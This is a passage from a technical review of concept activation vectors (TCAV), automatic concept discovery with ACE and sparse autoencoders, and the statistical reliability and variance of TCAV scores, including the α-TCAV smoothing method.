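If all the concept images have stripes on the left, the weights on the right stay close to zero, and the gradient there hardly affects the result. The CAV then represents "stripes on the left", even if it is labeled "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues show this by reshaping the CAV into the original grid and plotting the length of *vₚ* at each position.

They trained a network on Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, CAVs from images with stripes or triangles on the left scored high, while those from images with them on the right often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. This is correct behaviour, and it lets a user test whether position matters to a network. But it is a problem when the user doesn't know that the concept images favour one position.

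In the melanoma study, the CAVs for clinical concepts had most of their weight in the centre of the image, where the lesion is, but the CAV for dark borders had its weight mainly at the top in earlier layers. Nicolson and colleagues retrained the confounders' CAVs with randomly flipped images, which made the CAVs more accurate and their scores significant in more layers. But the flips hardly changed the weight pattern for dark borders, so the network seems to represent borders differently at different edges. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found that CAVs generally matched the intended concept better when they were trained either to ignore where the concept appears or to align with the region that shows it.

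### Letting an algorithm find the images

Even with good images, TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) proposed the ACE algorithm, which takes candidate concepts from images of the class itself.

ACE starts with 50 images of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to show whole objects, and the finer ones parts and textures. ACE enlarges the segments, about 7,250 in total, to the input size of Inception v3 and runs them through the network up to a late layer. K-means clustering then groups the segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of their activations. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster. It drops clusters that are too small or come from too few images, such as a cluster of many patches of the same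 lawn. Each remaining cluster serves as the set of images for one concept, and ACE ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and asked 30 people to judge the results. Given six images, the participants picked the one that did not belong 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. People can therefore see that the images in a group belong together, but they agree less on what the images show. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

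To test how important the concepts were, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 validation images. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They compared this with removing concepts in random order and from least to most important. These comparisons don't fully separate a concept's importance from its size, because removing a concept that covers most of the object also removes more of the image.

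In another test, they pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random places on a blank image. The network recognised more than 80% of these collages for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. They give the chance rate as 0.001%, but with 1,000 classes it is 0.1%. For many classes, then, the network can often recognise the class from these patches even when they are arranged at random.

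In the best-known result, players' jerseys ranked above the ball for basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at. A person choosing concepts by hand might not have thought of jerseys, which is a good argument for automatic discovery. The ranking itself is less certain, because the ball ranked first on Schrouff and colleagues' measure, which accounts for effect size.

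ACE also avoids some of the mismatch between probe and training data, since its segments come from the training images. But a small patch of fur enlarged to fill the frame is unlike anything in the training set, and the network may process it differently. Concepts have to be patches of an image, which rules out concepts such as symmetry or the number of objects. They also have to occur in pictures of the class, so ACE can't find concepts that count against the class because they are absent from it. It sometimes splits one concept into several, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. People still have to name the groups of segments, and ACE ranks them by TCAV score, so its ranking has the same weaknesses as that score.

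Even when a method discovers concepts automatically, someone still has to choose the comparison images. *ConEx* (2026) uses segments from the other discovered concepts and computes each concept vector as the difference of means. Each vector therefore depends on which other concepts the algorithm found.

Later methods changed how the algorithm finds concepts. K-means puts each segment in exactly one group, although a patch can be both striped and furry. ICE, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), and CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues (2023), factorise the activations so that one patch can combine several concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits Fel and colleagues with describing concept extraction in general as dictionary learning, which approximates the activations *a* as *Dz*. The columns of *D* are concept directions, and *z* holds the amount of each, with most entries zero. K-means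 is the special case in which *z* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders, first developed for language models, learn *D* together with a small network that computes *z*. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested sparse autoencoders on two large vision models, using human labels and pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly has stripes. Combinations of learned features matched the labels better than single features did, as expected if the autoencoder splits a human concept across several features. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably when only the attribute changed, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

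## How repeatable a TCAV score is and what its significance test shows

The TCAV score changes between runs even when the network, layer and concept images are fixed, because each run draws new comparison images and trains a new CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and so reach different conclusions about the same network.

### The original test

Kim and colleagues anticipated this, along with a related problem: any set of images produces a CAV, even a random one. They therefore repeat the training with fresh comparison images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores are consistent. A two-sided t-test decides whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless concept. The test statistic is

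*t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)*.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", the paper that introduced TCAV, also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. It sets that number at two, so a threshold of 5% becomes 2.5%. That threshold is lenient for a user who tries five concepts at ten layers. Even if no concept mattered, one or two of the 50 tests would, on average, come out significant by chance.

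The significance test removed some odd results. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had scored high for zebras, but the test rejected its CAVs there. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

But a significant score can still be very weak. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 runs, t ≈ 0.9, which is far from significant. With 500 runs, t ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant, although the concept's influence is the same. An average of about 0.51 is enough to pass with 500 runs. A concept that matters a great deal can also fail the test. If stripes strongly raise the logit for half the images and strongly lower it for the other half, every run gives a score of 0.5.

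### What the runs leave fixed

All 500 runs use the same concept images, so the test can't tell a user whether other pictures of stripes would have given the same score. Schnoor and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this leaves out. For a difference-of-means CAV trained on *n* concept images and *N* comparison images, the covariance is

*Σ(concept)/n + Σ(comparison)/N*,

where each Σ is the covariance of the activations in that group. With 50 concept images, 300 comparison images and a similar spread in both groups, the comparison images contribute only a seventh of the variance. Redrawing them reveals that seventh and nothing of the rest.

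As a result, the test can pass meaningless concepts. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random images, each run compares them with 50 others, and every run at the chosen layer gives a score of 0 or 1. The average activations of the 50 concept images differ from the overall average by chance, and this difference affects all 500 vectors. If the averages are normally distributed, the share of runs that score 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The t-test rejects a mean score of 0.5 whenever this share is outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55, so about 90% of such random concepts would pass.

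Later users often compare a concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5, as Nicolson and colleagues do. This helps near the output, where a random CAV also scores 0 or 1 in each run, so a single score of 1 is unremarkable. But a t-test between the two groups still compares only their averages. If random CAVs average 0.5 and one particular set of random images averages 0.8, enough runs will make that difference significant too. A stricter check is to run the whole procedure on many random concept sets and count how often their averages are as extreme as the real concept's. In the example above, where those averages spread evenly from 0 to 1, a concept would have to average above 0.975 or below 0.025 to be significant at the 5% level.

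The software examples are less demanding than the original paper. The sample call in Kim and colleagues' published code sets the number of random experiments to 2. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library Captum, trains five classifiers to separate positive adjectives from five sets of neutral text, then runs a t-test between the five "positive" scores and the five "neutral" ones. Each linear classifier produces both a positive and a neutral score, and its neutral vector is its positive vector reversed, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivity is exactly zero. The neutral scores therefore provide no independent baseline, and the test amounts to a comparison with 0.5 that counts every run twice.

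### Why more comparison images may not steady the score

One way to try to stabilize TCAV scores is to use more comparison images in each run. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that if the concept images stay the same, the variance of the CAV, summed over its components, falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of comparison images. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the gradient stays fixed.

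For logistic regression, the proof rests on four assumptions:

- The comparison images lie on all sides of the average concept image in activation space.
- The classifier's offset adjusts at a steady rate as comparison images come to outnumber concept images.
- The CAV approaches a fixed vector.
- Very large activations are rare.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the CAV approaches a fixed vector, which leaves only the rate of convergence to prove. For a CAV computed as a difference of means, the proof requires little more than independent draws, because the variance of an average of *N* images is the variance of one image divided by *N*.

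To test this, Wenkmann and Garreau varied *N* from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value and repeated everything ten times. The vectors became steadier in all four of their settings (images, tables, text and vision-language models), but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. The curves they fitted for one layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over stripes, zigzags and dots, give these values:

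| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the CAV variance fell exactly as 1/*N*, it would shrink by a factor of 30 over this range. It shrinks by a factor of about 21 with the difference of means, but only 1.6 with the support vector machine. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies as *N* grows without limit, but 300 images are evidently too few for the standard software's default method to benefit much. The remaining variation in the score is also small here. It was larger for the network that predicts income from tables, where the fitted curves for the support vector machine level off at standard deviations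 of about 0.23 to 0.31.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling off to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. In the earlier example with five images and the logit 2a₁ − a₂², the CAV was (0.6, 0.8) and the score was 0.6. If a new draw of comparison images turns the CAV by about 3 degrees, to (0.64, 0.768), the sensitivities become 0.97, 0.51, 0.20, 0.05 and −1.02. None changes by more than 0.18, but the sensitivity of the fourth image, which is borderline, rises from −0.08 to 0.05, and this raises the score to 0.8.

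This variation persists as *N* grows only if an image's sensitivity converges to exactly zero. Otherwise, the sign stops flipping once *N* is large enough, and the smaller the sensitivity is relative to the noise, the larger *N* must be. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.1 and the standard error is 1/√*N*. The sign is then wrong in 38% of runs with 10 comparison images, 16% with 100 and 4% with 300. A plateau between 10 and 300 images may therefore be a slow decline. For the support vector machine, the vector itself had barely converged, which may also contribute to the plateau.

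Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means and one large comparison set for users who need a stable vector, for example to steer a network's behaviour by changing its activations. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the comparison images among many runs of modest size and averaging the results. Averaging *s* independent scores divides the variance by *s*, and the variance of the average fell when they divided 2,000 comparison images among more runs.

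Using more concept images generally made the vectors and sensitivities steadier, but the effect on the TCAV score was less regular. A larger concept set can still represent the concept poorly.

### Counting borderline images as partial votes

Schnoor and colleagues change the score itself. Their method, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all the available images and replaces the yes-or-no count with

*score = average of Φ(κ · S/τ)*

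over the images of the class. *S* is an image's sensitivity and *τ* its standard error, meaning how much *S* would vary if the user drew new images and retrained the CAV. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An image with a clearly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1, but a borderline image counts as about one half. The number *κ* sets how sharp the transition is. A very large *κ* gives back the ordinary TCAV score, and a *κ* close to zero gives 0.5 for everything.

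In the five-image example, suppose every sensitivity has a standard error of 0.13, roughly the amount by which the 3-degree turn changed the fourth image's sensitivity. With *κ* = 1, that image's vote rises from 0.27 to 0.65 when the CAV turns, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The smoothed score rises from 0.60 to 0.72, while the ordinary score rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of *κ*. Setting *κ* = 1 gives a calibrated score, meaning that each image's score is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, if the user had no prior expectation and the errors are normally distributed. Setting *κ* = 1/√(*s* − 1), which is 0.5 for *s* = 5, gives a score with the same expected value as the average of *s* separate runs that split the same total number of images between them.

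The table compares the options for a single image under their normal model. The true sensitivity is zero in the first column of numbers. In the other three, it is positive and equal to the standard error of a CAV trained on all the images, so the correct vote is 1.

| Score | Variance, true sensitivity zero | Average vote, true sensitivity positive | Variance, true sensitivity positive | Mean squared error, true sensitivity positive |
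|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one CAV | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Average of five runs | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Smoothed, matched to five runs | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Smoothed, calibrated | 0.083 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The ordinary score has the least bias and by far the most variance. Averaging five runs removes most of the variance, but each run uses only a fifth of the images and gets the sign wrong more often, which pulls the average towards 0.5. The matched score has the same bias as the five-run average and, when the true sensitivity is zero, about a third less variance. The calibrated score has more variance than the matched score but less bias, and it has the lowest squared error in this case. No value of *κ* is best for every true sensitivity, and the ordinary score is hard to improve on when the effect is strong. If the true sensitivity is three standard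 errors above zero, the ordinary vote averages 0.999 and the five-run vote only 0.91.

Users have to estimate *τ*, which is easy if they compute the CAV as a difference of means. They take the dot product of each training image's activations with the gradient, compute the variance of these dot products in each group, divide each variance by that group's size and add the two results. There is no such simple formula for a CAV computed with a support vector machine. The guarantee that the matched score never varies more than the five-run average also assumes that the user knows the CAV's covariance exactly.

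### Whether to split the images

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the images among several runs, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all of them. They disagree partly because they consider different splits. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the comparison images and reuse all the concept images in every run. Schnoor and colleagues assume that the concept images are split too, which is a drawback when a user has only 50 of them and each of five runs gets ten.

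Comparison images are usually easy to get, so a user of the ordinary score can often draw new ones for each run without making the sets smaller. Averaging over runs is then still worthwhile, although it can't reduce the error that comes from the shared concept images. The smoothed score seems better when images are scarce and the user computes the CAV as a difference of means, because *τ* then also includes the uncertainty from the concept images.

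Schnoor and colleagues found that the variance of the class score fell with more images for every method they tested, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly than 1/*N*. They used CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as colours and patterns, and a ResNet-18 with a newly trained final part. They tested ten attributes and ten species, and trained 250 CAVs in each setting from 40, 160 or 400 images. Their results are compatible with Wenkmann and Garreau's, because Schnoor and colleagues used the difference of means, and Wenkmann and Garreau's curves for that method also keep falling for most of the range. The plateau is therefore mainly a concern for the other estimators and for concepts with many borderline images.

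Smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest. The rankings from the matched score and the five-run average were almost identical, as were those from the calibrated score and ordinary TCAV. α-TCAV helps users see how uncertain each score is, but it adds little for those who only want to rank clearly different concepts.

The choice of reference images mattered more. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so a vector that contrasts all birds with an attribute and all birds without it may partly represent species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second, balanced reference vector by contrasting birds within each species and averaging the results. The share of images with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two vectors. The error of some smoothed scores, measured against the balanced vector, grew slightly as the number of images increased, because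 the CAVs were getting closer to the first, unbalanced vector.
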